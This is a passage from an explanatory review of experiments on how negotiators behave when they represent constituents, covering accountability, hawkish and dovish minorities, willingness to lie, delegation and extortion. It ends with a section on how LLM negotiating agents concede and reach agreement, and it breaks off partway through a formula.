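Representatives are most clearly shown to become more cooperative under accountability, rather than tougher, when they expect to cooperate with the opponent later. This condition has the best support because Ben-Yoav and Pruitt compared accountable and unaccountable negotiators both with and without that expectation. Collectivist values may also reverse the effect, at least when the opponent is similar to the negotiator, but a larger experiment that observes behaviour directly is needed to test this. Process accountability reverses the usual harm to joint outcomes by making representatives answer for how they negotiate rather than for the result.

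Representatives are certainly softer when explicitly asked to cooperate than when asked to compete. Current evidence suggests that a request to cooperate removes most of the toughness that comes from having constituents, but it is unclear whether it makes representatives more cooperative than negotiators without constituents. Negotiating in a team weakens the effect of accountability by spreading responsibility. Bipartisan roles and having no term limits made negotiators more flexible, but the experiment had no unaccountable group, so it cannot show whether either makes accountable negotiators more cooperative than unaccountable ones.

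## Whom does a representative follow when constituents disagree?

When constituents disagree, representatives tend to follow the hawks, even if the doves outnumber them. This tendency seems weaker when the hawks have low status in the group. In the experiments described so far, constituents usually said nothing or all wanted the same thing. A real tenants' association is more likely to have one member who wants to fight any rent increase and three who would accept a small one to stay on good terms with the landlord. A representative who followed the majority would be conciliatory.

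### How few hawks does it take?

In *When constituencies speak in multiple tongues* (Steinel, De Dreu and colleagues, 2009), people negotiated as sellers for a group with a hawkish and a dovish faction. In three experiments, a minority of hawks was enough to make the sellers competitive. The sellers were more conciliatory only when every constituent urged cooperation.

It made no difference whether the agreement supposedly needed approval from a majority of the group or from everyone in it. This is surprising, because a few hawks can block a deal only if the vote has to be unanimous. It also made no difference whether the sellers were pro-social (generally caring about other people's results as well as their own) or pro-self (caring mainly about their own).

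In *Why hawks fly higher than doves*, Aaldering and De Dreu (2012) had representatives negotiate an integrative task for constituents with a hawkish or dovish majority and a minority of high or low status. Representatives reached better agreements with a dovish majority than with a hawkish one, but only if the hawkish minority had low status. When the hawkish minority had high status, agreements were as poor as with a hawkish majority.

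The two results don't necessarily conflict, even though any hawkish minority was enough in the first set of experiments. Every group in the 2012 experiment had a minority, so there were no unanimous doves to compare with, and low-status hawks may also have done some harm. The experiments also measured different things. A seller can bargain a little more competitively because of one hawk and still find the trade that serves both sides.

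*Negotiating as a Group Representative* reports that hawks also have less influence when experimenters first put representatives in a cooperative frame of mind (pro-social priming). This is harder to reconcile with the finding that the sellers' own values made no difference. Perhaps a reminder just before the talks affects people more than their general disposition does, as Druckman's 1994 results on orientation also suggest.

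### Hawks against hawks, and hawks against doves

How much hawkish constituents help or hurt the outcome depends on whom their representative negotiates with. In *How representatives with a dovish constituency reach higher individual and joint outcomes*, Aaldering and Ten Velden (2018) paired representatives whose constituents held the same views. Representatives of dovish constituents exchanged more information, used fewer contentious tactics, reached fewer impasses and made better agreements. Representatives of hawkish constituents demanded more but got less, even for their own side.

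*Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (2022) repeated this comparison and then added mixed pairs. In the first experiment, 186 people, mostly students, negotiated an employment contract in pairs, one for the union and one for management. Each saw a list of five hawkish and five dovish messages. Three messages of the same kind were in red, supposedly because the constituents had chosen them. Participants could win €30 if their constituents approved of the agreement. Each pair negotiated five issues twice by online chat, once as a distributive task and once as an integrative one. In the integrative task, splitting every issue gave each side 645 points, and the best trade gave each 810.

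The second experiment used the same tasks with 220 people, but one member of each pair had hawkish constituents and the other had dovish ones. The experimenters did not tell the pairs about this difference. The table combines the two experiments, with percentages and averages calculated from the reported counts and means.

| Constituents of the two sides | Impasses, distributive task | Impasses, integrative task | Average points per side, integrative task |
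|---|---|---|---|
| Both dovish | 21% | 9% | 673 |
| Both hawkish | 37% | 28% | 634 |
| One of each | 15% | 13% | Hawkish side 764, dovish side 576 |

In the integrative task, pairs deadlocked about three times as often when both sides had hawkish constituents as when both had dovish ones (p = 0.014). The difference in the distributive task was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.096). This is better evidence on impasses than most of the early experiments provide, but it concerns what constituents want rather than whether negotiators have to answer to them.

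The gap between 673 and 634 points comes almost entirely from these impasses. The researchers counted an impasse as 495 points for each side, half of the lowest total that any pair had agreed on. By a rough calculation, pairs that reached agreement averaged about 689 points in both groups. Hawkish constituents therefore made agreement less likely but don't seem to have made the agreements worse. The 2018 experiment found better agreements as well as fewer impasses, but the better agreements may have the same explanation if it scored impasses in a similar way.

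Representatives of doves did well against each other, but representatives of hawks exploited them in both tasks. In the distributive task, the hawkish side averaged 651 points and the dovish side 507. In the integrative task, the dovish side averaged less than it would have got by splitting every issue. The paper reports p = 0.053 for the difference in the integrative task, after adjusting for task order and the negotiators' roles. This probably understates the evidence, because a gap of 188 points across 110 pairs is more than six standard errors from zero. The mixed pairs earned almost exactly as much in total as the dovish pairs (1,341 points against 1,346), so the hawks gained about as much as the doves lost.

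These averages seem to put the two constituencies in a prisoner's dilemma. Hawkish constituents earn more than dovish ones would against either kind of opponent, but both sides earn less when both are hawkish than when both are dovish. This depends on an impasse being worth 495 points. If it were worth nothing, a representative facing a hawkish side would average about 494 points with hawkish constituents and 513 with dovish ones. Having hawkish constituents would then not help against a hawkish side, as in the game of chicken. Both calculations compare separate experiments, so a difference as small as 19 points could easily be due to chance.

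Half of the participants in each experiment knew from the start that they would negotiate with the same person twice, but this had no significant effect on their results. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt's accountable negotiators, by contrast, did better when they expected to cooperate with their opponent afterwards. A negotiator might see a second negotiation as another chance to win rather than as cooperation. The constituents' messages may also have left representatives little reason to guess what would please them, and the prospect of working together could have made the most difference when they had to guess.

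A third experiment described the future in more attractive terms. 284 people in the UK imagined being a lawyer negotiating a patent licence fee between 500,000 and 2,500,000, and had to reply to an offer of 750,000. On average, those with hawkish clients asked for about 1,970,000 and those with dovish clients for about 1,630,000 (r = 0.36). Some participants also read that success would open the door to future business with the other company, and they asked for about 190,000 less than those who didn't. Most of the reduction came from participants with hawkish clients, but the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.069). Nobody bargained in this experiment, so it shows only how people would begin.

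### Permission to lie

Representing others can also make people more willing to deceive the other side. In an online experiment, 173 people imagined negotiating over an advertising campaign, either for a team or for themselves. Those who represented a team were more willing to use tactics such as false promises and misrepresentation (r = 0.21). The effect is close in size to the average effect of representation on concessions in Druckman's meta-analysis.

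In another experiment, 171 students were divided into groups, most of which read messages from four constituents. The number of constituents who were permissive about lying, rather than strict, ranged from none to all four. Students' average willingness to use unethical tactics was 2.5 when no constituent was permissive, 2.9 when one was, 4.4 when three were and 4.5 when all four were. Students who received no messages averaged 3.7. Willingness rose fairly steadily with the number of permissive constituents, so a permissive minority did not have the outsized influence that hawkish minorities have.

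Constituents' messages also changed how representatives negotiated. In a computer negotiation with 109 students, those whose constituents were mostly permissive sent an average of 3.9 dishonest messages, compared with 1.8 for those whose constituents were mostly strict. Students whose constituents said nothing about honesty sent 2.8, which did not differ significantly from either group.

In two further experiments, with 167 and 322 people, representatives with competitive constituents were about as willing to deceive as those with permissive ones, and more willing than those with mostly strict ones, by 0.72 and 0.62 points. This could mean that asking for a tough negotiator encourages lying, which would be more worrying, or only that it fails to discourage lying. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because neither included representatives who had heard nothing from their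 constituents. The second is plausible because, in the earlier experiment with students, representatives who had heard nothing were 0.81 points more willing to deceive than those who had heard from three strict constituents and one permissive one.

### The representative's own place in the group

Representatives also have their own interests, including being accepted by the group. Van Kleef, Steinel and colleagues (2006), in *Group Member Prototypicality and Intergroup Negotiation*, gave 114 Australian students a fake personality test. It supposedly showed that each student was either a typical member of a certain group or had only just qualified for it. Each student then represented the group in a negotiation over how many points it would receive for three car advertisements. The opponent was a computer program that made the same series of offers to everyone.

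Half of the students believed that their group was watching on screen and that they could explain themselves afterwards. Among these students, borderline members sent more competitive messages and fewer cooperative ones than typical members did. When the students believed that nobody was watching, the messages of borderline and typical members did not differ significantly. Borderline members did not demand significantly more points in either condition.

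In a second experiment, all 110 students believed that their group was watching, and some were told that it was unusually creative. Borderline members again sent more competitive messages, an average of 1.9 over six rounds compared with 1.1 for typical members. They also demanded more points, but only when the group seemed creative and therefore attractive to join. The evidence for higher demands is marginal (p = 0.05), but Van Kleef and colleagues give a plausible explanation. A tough message can impress the group at little risk, while a high demand might leave the group with nothing, so people make high demands only if they badly want to be accepted.

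*How intragroup dynamics affect behavior in intergroup conflict* (2010) reports a computer negotiation with 107 participants. Typical group members were more cooperative when the group's norm was to cooperate than when it was to compete. Borderline members followed the norm only if they had a strong need to belong, which suggests that they are not simply tougher people. So a group that wants cooperation may be able to rely on its typical members, but on borderline members only if they care about being accepted.

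A wish for acceptance can also improve a negotiation. *On being peripheral and paying attention* reports four experiments in which borderline members who were accountable thought harder about the negotiation than typical members did. They bought and remembered more information, responded more to the other side's emotions, and reached more integrative agreements. This is consistent with the tough messages they sent in the earlier experiments, because the opponent there was a program and could not take offence. With a human opponent, the outcome presumably depends partly on whether they put more effort into looking tough or into understanding the other side.

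*Interest (mis)alignments in representative negotiations* (Aaldering, Greer and colleagues, 2013) studied representatives whose own interests differed from those of their constituents. Pro-social representatives were more willing than pro-self ones to give up some of their own gains for the combined benefit of their constituents and the other side. But both types were reluctant to accommodate the other side when doing so would hurt both themselves and their constituents. In a second experiment, pro-social representatives sacrificed more when only their constituents would benefit than when the other side would benefit too. Their generosity was mostly toward their own group, so it could make them tougher opponents.

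### Why do hawks count for more?

Steinel and colleagues conclude that representatives give more weight to hawkish messages than to dovish ones. One possible reason is that a hawkish message is more informative. Suppose a representative thinks it equally likely that her group would forgive a soft deal and that it would not. She expects 90 per cent of members to send dovish messages if the group is forgiving. She expects 70 per cent to do so even if it is unforgiving, because many people like to sound reasonable. A hawkish message is then three times as likely to come from an unforgiving group (30 per cent against 10 per cent), while a dovish message is only slightly more likely to come from a forgiving one. After three dovish messages and one hawkish one, the odds that the group is unforgiving are

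3 × (70/90)³ ≈ 1.4 to 1.

One hawk has outweighed three doves, although the representative has reasoned correctly from what she believes.

People seem to read hostile signals this way in at least one other setting. In a survey experiment reported in *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) found that Americans took other states' aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility but doubted their conciliatory ones. This is only an analogy, since a representative knows her constituents better than most people know a foreign government and has less reason to suspect them of bluffing.

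Another possible reason is that representatives risk more by disappointing hawks. A hawk may be furious about a concession, while a dove may grumble about a tough deal but still enjoy the money. The importance of status fits this explanation, because high-status members can usually do more to punish a representative. It also fits the first explanation, because their views may better predict what the group will decide. Aaldering and De Dreu's representatives apparently thought their constituents were most cooperative, and most likely to approve of the agreement, when the majority was dovish and the hawks had low status. These results make it difficult to tell whether representatives were responding to what constituents wanted or to what they would punish.

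Two findings count against the explanation that representatives feared disappointing hawks. First, the voting rule made no difference. If representatives had worried that their agreement would be rejected, a hawkish minority should have influenced them more when it had a veto.

The second is the last of the 2022 experiments, in which 319 people responded to the same patent dispute. Some read that pleasing their clients was important for the firm's reputation and that the clients would complete a satisfaction survey. Others read that pleasing the clients was not so important, that it would not affect the firm's reputation or their own pay, and that there would be no survey. A third group read nothing about this. Lawyers with hawkish clients asked for more than lawyers with dovish clients (r = 0.31), and this difference did not depend significantly on what the lawyers had read about pleasing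 their clients (p = 0.71).

This experiment comes close to the missing test of whether representatives respond to what constituents want or only to their power. It suggests that knowing constituents' wishes is largely enough to influence representatives, though accountability still had a small effect. Lawyers with little reason to please their clients would have settled for about 110,000 less than lawyers who had read nothing about accountability (p = 0.02). But the clients were imaginary and all on the same side, so the experiment can't show whether fear of constituents matters more when they are real and disagree.

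Evidence on constituents' emotions is mixed. *Parochial and universal cooperation in intergroup conflicts* (2014), a dissertation, found that representatives cooperated more with the other side when constituents expressed approval of a cooperative first offer. In a master's thesis, *The influence of constituents’ emotions on bargaining behavior in representative negotiation* (2016), van Erck had 107 people set a price for a group that sold course summaries. They showed the group a proposed price, received a happy or angry reaction, and then made their final offer. Pro-social representatives raised the price after a happy reaction. After an angry one, representatives lowered it whether or not they were pro-social, although van Erck had predicted that anger would make them more competitive or have no effect. Some may have taken the anger to mean that they had asked for too much and might lose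 the sale. This result does not support the idea that representatives get tougher because they fear angry constituents.

A simpler explanation is that representatives begin by assuming their constituents want a win, as Benton and Druckman's results suggested. If so, a hawkish minority only has to keep the doves from being unanimous, and the representative will keep acting on that assumption. The experiments on lying fit this explanation. Students who had heard nothing about lying were about halfway between those with strict constituents and those with permissive ones, so neither view was closer to what they already assumed, and a minority on either side had only a modest influence.

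The comparison is imperfect because lying breaks a moral rule and competing usually doesn't. A direct test would compare representatives who hear from one hawk and three doves with representatives who hear nothing. If representatives give hawkish messages extra weight, the first group should be tougher. If they simply assume that their constituents want a win, the two groups should be about equally tough.

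## Do constituents gain from a tougher representative?

A tough representative can win constituents a larger share of any agreement, but they end up better off only if the representative still reaches agreement often enough. Constituents tend to gain when the other side is conciliatory or can't easily refuse, and to lose when it is just as tough. They don't seem very good at telling these situations apart. In several experiments, they chose, judged or watched negotiators in ways that had little to do with what they earned.

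### How often does a tough representative have to succeed?

Soft representatives also sometimes fail to reach agreement, although the earlier example of a seller who demanded 280 treated an even split as certain. Suppose two sides can gain 100 between them if they agree and nothing if they don't. A soft representative asks for half and reaches agreement 90 per cent of the time, so the constituents can expect 0.9 × 50 = 45. A tough representative who asks for 60 has to reach agreement at least 75 per cent of the time to do as well, because 0.75 × 60 = 45.

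The threshold is higher if a failed negotiation does damage. If failure leads to a strike in which each side loses 20, the soft representative's constituents expect 45 − 0.1 × 20 = 43, and the tough representative has to succeed about 79 per cent of the time to match that.

The other side may also have a tough representative. Suppose a tough and a soft representative agree 80 per cent of the time, while two tough ones agree 70 per cent of the time and split the gains evenly because neither can push the other below half.

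| Representatives | Chance of agreement | Our constituents expect | Their constituents expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both soft | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| Ours tough, theirs soft | 80% | 48 | 32 |
| Ours soft, theirs tough | 80% | 32 | 48 |
| Both tough | 70% | 35 | 35 |

With these numbers, constituents do better with a tough representative whether the other side's is soft (48 against 45) or tough (35 against 32), but if both sides choose tough ones, each gets 10 less than if both had chosen soft ones. The averages for hawkish and dovish constituencies in the 2022 experiments had the same pattern. The advantage against a tough opponent depends on how often two tough representatives deadlock. If they agreed less than 64 per cent of the time, constituents would do better with a soft representative.

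Economists have studied a similar problem in which two competing firms can each pay their manager a bonus for sales as well as for profit. The bonus makes the manager sell aggressively, which should lead the rival to sell less. In theory both owners offer the bonus, and both earn less than if neither had. But in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners rarely chose the bonus. They were right to avoid it, because managers did not respond to unequal contracts as the theory predicts. People can evidently avoid this outcome when aggression doesn't make the other side back down.

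### When a hard line pays

Constituents have the most to gain from a tough representative when the other side cooperates. Enzle and his colleagues found in 1992 that representatives exploited cooperative partners more than people playing for themselves did, and got better results. Representatives with hawkish constituents also did well against representatives of doves. But constituents can't count on their representative meeting such a partner, especially if the other side's constituents also want a tough representative.

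The economist Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a delegate who cannot yield has more bargaining power than one who can. For example, the owner of a machine might forbid her representative to sell it for less than 280 and then make herself unreachable. A buyer who would pay up to 300 should accept, because buying at 280 gains him 20 and holding out gains him nothing. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which a seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying her representative a commission above it.

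Schelling's tactic requires the buyer to know about the limit and believe that the owner won't change it. The owner also has to guess accurately how much the buyer would pay. If the buyer would pay only 270, the owner loses a sale that could have gained her up to 70 over her minimum of 200. And if the buyer has sent a representative who may not go above 220, the two representatives can't make a deal, although any price between 200 and 300 would have suited the people they represent.

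Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, tested how often such limits cause failure. People who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always find the available gains, but negotiations outside it often break down. The researchers suspected that this was because people outside the laboratory usually negotiate through others, and they did find that substantially more of the gains were lost when representatives did the bargaining. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), about 6 per cent of the face-to-face negotiations ended without a deal, compared with roughly 15 per cent when one side used a representative and set them a price limit.

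The main cause of the failures was the limit constituents set, rather than how their representatives bargained. Whether representatives earned a commission or a fixed fee made little difference. A fixed fee gives a representative no financial reason to fight for a good price, but constituents made up for this by setting tighter limits. The toughness here came from the constituents' instructions, whereas representatives in the psychologists' experiments were tough because they expected to answer for the result. Constituents were therefore responsible for many of the failures.

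Because agreements fell from 94 to 85 in every 100, those constituents needed about 11 per cent more from each one to break even. Somebody who would have taken half of the gains in person would need about 55 per cent through a representative. That is probably a slight overestimate, because neither side knew exactly what the other could accept, and a tight limit is most likely to prevent deals that had little to gain. The constituents' side won an even larger share when they could consult their representative four times instead of once.

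Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers who sent a delegate got a larger share, whether the experimenters required them to use one or let them choose. Schelling's argument doesn't explain this, because a proposer in this game makes a single final offer and has no chance to yield even without a delegate. Responders got a smaller share when they sent a delegate whose terms the proposer could not see, because proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a poor offer.

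Sutan and Vranceanu suggest in *Lying about Delegation* that proposers gained because responders could no longer blame them for an unfair offer, or did not want to punish the delegate for it. Their own experiment fits this explanation, because responders were more willing to accept a poor offer when proposers could claim, truthfully or not, that somebody else had made the decision. But the poor offer also left the proposer with 140 or 160 out of 200, compared with 170 in a version without delegates, so responders may have accepted it partly because it looked less greedy.

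Fershtman and Gneezy also paid the delegates separately from the sum the players were dividing. Real constituents have to pay their representative out of what they win. If a delegate raises a proposer's share from 50 to 58 but charges 10, the proposer keeps 48 and would have done better alone.

The version without delegates shows how asking for a larger share can leave proposers with less money, because responders may reject the offer. Proposers had 200 units and could offer the responder either 30, keeping 170, or 80, keeping 120. They made the low offer 44 per cent of the time, and responders accepted it only 54 per cent of the time, so it earned the proposer about 92 units on average. The high offer would have earned more if responders accepted it at least 77 per cent of the time, and responders in ultimatum games almost always accept offers that close to half.

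### When it costs more than it wins

The same thing can happen over many rounds. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched people with a co-player who followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. An extortioner cooperates just enough that the other player gains by cooperating more. Every extortioner earned more than its human opponent, but the extortioners earned less than the generous co-players did. People who noticed the unfairness refused to cooperate fully, even though this also reduced their own earnings.

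Constituents should not judge a representative by comparing their own result with the other side's, because a representative who does better than every opponent may still gain less for them than one who never does.

*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people try to use extortion to earn more than their opponents, but succeed only when extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium, where neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise, their attempts only made cooperation break down. Whether toughness works therefore depends partly on whether the other side's best response is to give in.

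In integrative tasks, a tough representative can also reduce the total the two sides share. In the earlier example with two issues, winning 60 of the 100 points from an ordinary compromise is worse than getting 80, half of the 160 points available from a trade. Watched representatives reached lower joint outcomes in the surveillance experiments, which seems to be this kind of loss.

The political scientist David Stasavage (2004) offers an explanation of why public bargaining might have this effect even when everyone is sensible. Constituents are often unsure whether their representative shares their aims. If they can watch, the representative can show loyalty by taking an uncompromising position. Even a loyal representative who privately thinks a compromise would be best for constituents has a reason to do this, so bargaining breaks down more often. Stasavage does not conclude that representatives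 should always meet in private, because privacy also makes it easier for a disloyal one to act against constituents' interests.

Legislators seem to agree with him about posturing. *Closed-Door Compromise*, an essay by Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong for the Social Science Research Council, describes an experiment with 208 American legislators and 141 members of staff at a 2017 conference. Participants read that opponents had invited a legislator to a meeting to discuss spending on an issue. In one version the local paper would report every proposal and counterproposal, and in the other only the outcome. Participants thought that a compromise was less likely in the public meeting but that legislators would be more likely to attend it, perhaps because voters dislike secrecy.

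This survey was about an imaginary meeting, so it shows what politicians expect, not what they do. The essay's main real-life example is the failed 2011 budget negotiation between President Barack Obama and House Speaker John Boehner. They tried to bargain in private, but leaks revealed some of the concessions under discussion before either man could show his supporters what he had won in return. Concessions look worst at that point because voters can't yet weigh them against the gains in the whole agreement.

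### Would voters elect an extortioner?

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) tested whom people choose to represent them when a failed negotiation would cost them money. In the study, 630 students played a game modelled on climate summits. In the simplest version, six players had €40 each and could pay some of it into a climate account over ten rounds. If they paid in at least €120 between them, half of their total, everyone kept what they had left. If they paid in less, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing what they had left.

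In another version, 18 students formed six "countries" of three. In each country, one member acted as representative and decided how much of the country's €120 to contribute, while the other two watched. The computer chose the representatives at random for the first game. Before the second and third games, the members of each country wrote pledges about how they would play, then voted to keep their representative or elect another.

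The game rewards extortion up to a point. If one of six players refuses to pay anything, the other five can still reach the target by paying €24 each, which leaves them €16. If they also refuse, they can expect to keep only €4 of their €40, so they do better by paying, even though it is unfair. With two refusers, the remaining four have to pay €30 and keep €10, which is still better than €4. With three, the others would have to pay everything they have, so they do better by refusing too. A country can therefore gain a great deal from a stubborn representative, as long as few other countries have one.

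Representatives were tougher even before anybody had voted. In the first game, they contributed less than players in groups of six who decided for themselves (p = 0.019), although both were chosen at random. Of the 15 groups with representatives, 5 reached the target (33 per cent), compared with 9 of the 15 groups of six (60 per cent). This difference is less certain than the difference in contributions (exact test, p = 0.27).

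Voters then chose somewhat more selfish representatives. The representatives they re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out (p = 0.01), though after the second game this was only a tendency. Players who had pledged to contribute less than their fair share were more common among the winners than among all players, but the difference was significant only in the second election. Those who were elected kept their pledges.

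Players mostly voted for candidates who would act as they would have. Those who had made selfish pledges cast 71 per cent of their votes for selfish candidates, and those who had made fair pledges cast 79 per cent of theirs for fair ones. PsyPost's *Study* (2016), a reprint of the Max Planck Society's press release, reports that voters elected selfish candidates in most cases, but the paper claims only that elections favoured them.

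Some voters may also have been reacting to failure. Most groups missed the target in the first game, and in those groups a fair representative had wasted more of the country's money than a tougher one. Voters could reasonably replace a representative who had trusted other countries too much, even if the other countries were at fault.

Milinski and colleagues conclude that everybody gains from extortion, but that extortionate representatives and their groups gain the most. In every game, players who contributed less than their share earned more than those who contributed their full share, even counting the games in which everybody lost. By the third game, fair representatives made up the selfish ones' entire shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups, up from 4 in the first.

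That is true only compared with missing the target. On average, groups with representatives earned less than groups of six who played for themselves. Even countries with selfish representatives earned less per person than selfish players did without representatives (p = 0.02). This is close to the result the table of tough and soft representatives would predict. Each country had a reason to send a tough representative, but collectively they would have been better off if none had. The experiment can't show how much a given country would have earned with a different representative, because after the first game the representatives were elected rather than picked at random.

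Representatives reached the target more often in the second and third games than groups in a third version, in which 18 students all decided for themselves, but the difference was not significant. A large constituency may therefore need representatives to reach agreement, even if it tends to elect rather selfish ones.

### Judging the result and watching the talks

Constituents can learn to pick a representative who earns them more when the other side can't reject a tough offer. In an experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber (2010), people hired someone to decide how much of their money to give to a stranger, who had to accept the amount. The least generous representative was therefore always the most profitable, and *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* describes how people increasingly hired those who gave away least.

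The result changed when the other side could refuse the offer. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had people play an ultimatum game in which some made their own offers and others had to hire a representative to make them. Those who had to use a representative ended up offering more. The researchers attribute the contrast with earlier experiments partly to the responders' power to refuse and partly to the form of the representatives' contracts. So competition for work does not always make representatives tougher.

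In many negotiations, however, constituents find it hard to tell which demands were sensible. The dissertation *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation* found that constituents rated representatives more highly and were more likely to rehire them when their offers matched what the constituents expected, regardless of how the negotiation turned out. Constituents did not learn to overcome this bias with time. The dissertation explains it by naive realism, the tendency to assume that one sees a situation as it is and that anyone who sees it differently must be mistaken.

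It didn't matter whether an offer was higher or lower than constituents expected, which suggests that they are biased towards what they expect and not towards toughness as such. But if they expect toughness, this bias will protect a tough representative from being judged by results. Suppose constituents think that 60 is the right demand. One representative demands 60 and reaches agreement 60 per cent of the time, earning them 36 on average. Another demands 50 and earns them 45 on average. The constituents may well rehire the first. A representative who understands this has little reason to look for the demand that earns constituents the most.

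Watching a negotiation might protect constituents better than judging it afterwards. *Bargaining under surveillance* (Sääksvuori and Ramalingam) tested how much people would pay to watch, and whether watching helped them. A proposer and a responder chatted by text for up to three minutes about how to divide 29 units, each worth a euro or a pound, between themselves and a third person. The third person had no say, but in some versions could read the chat.

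The third person got an average of 4.9 units when nobody was reading the conversation, and 4.5 when somebody was and the negotiators knew it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Being read did not make the conversations noticeably longer or shorter. Yet 68 per cent were willing to pay half a unit for the right to read them.

People may have been willing to pay to watch partly because they overestimated what their presence would achieve. Those who could buy the right to watch and have the negotiators told about it expected to receive 7.2 units, about twice what they got. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people would pay almost as much to read the conversation of another group whose decision didn't affect them (0.78 units on average, compared with 0.83 for their own group). They seem to have been curious, or to have valued knowing for its own sake.

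The experiment had only 31 unwatched and 25 watched groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.2 units to a gain of about 1.2, and even a 1-unit gain would have been worth the price most people were willing to pay. The negotiators also did not represent the person watching, who had no power to reward or dismiss them. Real constituents often have that power, so their representatives have much more reason to care who is watching, and may respond by bargaining harder rather than by getting them a better deal.

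## How do AI negotiators behave when told whom they serve and what that principal wants?

AI negotiators nearly always reach agreement. When they are given only a role and a set of payoffs, they tend to yield, though how much and in which role varies a good deal between models. A principal's instructions can change the result considerably, but it is much less clear whether having to answer to someone makes agents bargain harder. In the closest test so far, the presence of a principal who gave no advice made no difference to what the agent earned.

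A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, writes each AI agent's offers and messages. An experimenter gives each agent a written prompt describing its role, its limits and what each result is worth. Two agents then exchange offers until they agree or run out of turns. Often the same model plays both sides, which researchers call self-play.

### Agreement comes easily

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between agents that used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a payment, and only the buyer had private information about demand. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time. In the human experiments with hawkish and dovish constituents, between 9 and 37 per cent of pairs deadlocked. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Liang and Xu cite an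 experiment in which Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found language-model agents more oriented towards agreement than people.

The agents were slow to agree, however. Liang and Xu calculate that two sides in equilibrium would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took 2.98. The delay matters if the gains shrink with each extra round. If they shrink by 10 per cent a round, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first.

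The differences between models suggest that agents were slow to agree because they were searching for a good contract, not because they were being tough. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) and captured more of the available gains (98.9 per cent against 91.0). In 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money when it should have walked away. This happened in 0.6 per cent of negotiations between mid-tier models and in none between the strongest.

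When agents almost always agree, the share they win is more informative than the number of deals they close, because an agent that never fails to agree may be asking for too little. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, had 13 agents bargain over a price in the same 1,800 episodes against a simulated opponent with fixed rules. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much they got from each one.

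### Which side gives way?

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how four small OpenAI models and people negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so an even split was $230,000. Each model negotiated against itself 100 times. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same scenario.

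Shah and colleagues also measured how rigidly each side conceded. They fitted a curve to its offers,

y = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the round, y is the offer, a is the pace of concessions and b is half the distance the negotiator is willing to move. If T is the number of rounds, the Concession-Rigidity Index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a|T).

The index is close to 1 when someone makes nearly all their concessions in a short burst and close to 0 when they concede steadily. The buyer's share in the table uses the median price.

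| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's share of the gains | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.56 |

By this index, the models' buyers were much more flexible than human buyers, and Shah and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1-mini's buyer was too compliant. But that buyer typically got the lowest price the seller could accept, so it was the sellers who gave way. The formula for the index leaves out b, so it measures how negotiators spread their concessions over time, not how much they concede. Sellers using three of the models often revealed their minimum price early, despite instructions not to.

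Which side was in the stronger position also had little effect on the agents' prices. In one scenario the seller had a good alternative buyer and plenty of time, and in another the seller had neither. When the prompt included details of the house and its neighbourhood, three of the four models reached the same median price in both scenarios. The fourth, o4-mini, sold for less when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when the seller was weak ($235,000).

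Those details mattered more than bargaining power did. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios without them, and at $230,000 or more in all six with them. Newer models may well be more consistent than these four, but an agent that looks soft or tough in one experiment may look that way because of how its prompt was worded, and a slightly different prompt might reverse the result.

A seller can also yield too much because it knows what the buyer wants. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents, both running Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery time and warranty. They told the buyer, the seller, both or neither which terms mattered most to the other side, and ran 100 negotiations in each condition. Informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly.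 But when only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller worse than when neither was informed.

To find out why, Cosentino and colleagues looked at each change in an agent's offer. They first measured how far the agent moved towards what it believed the other side wanted:

c = Σ max(0, d × Δ).

Here Δ is the change in a term, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d is 1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. They also measured what the agent gained on its own K most important terms:

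g = (1/K) Σ s × Δ,

where s is 1 if the agent wants more of the term and −1 if it wants less.

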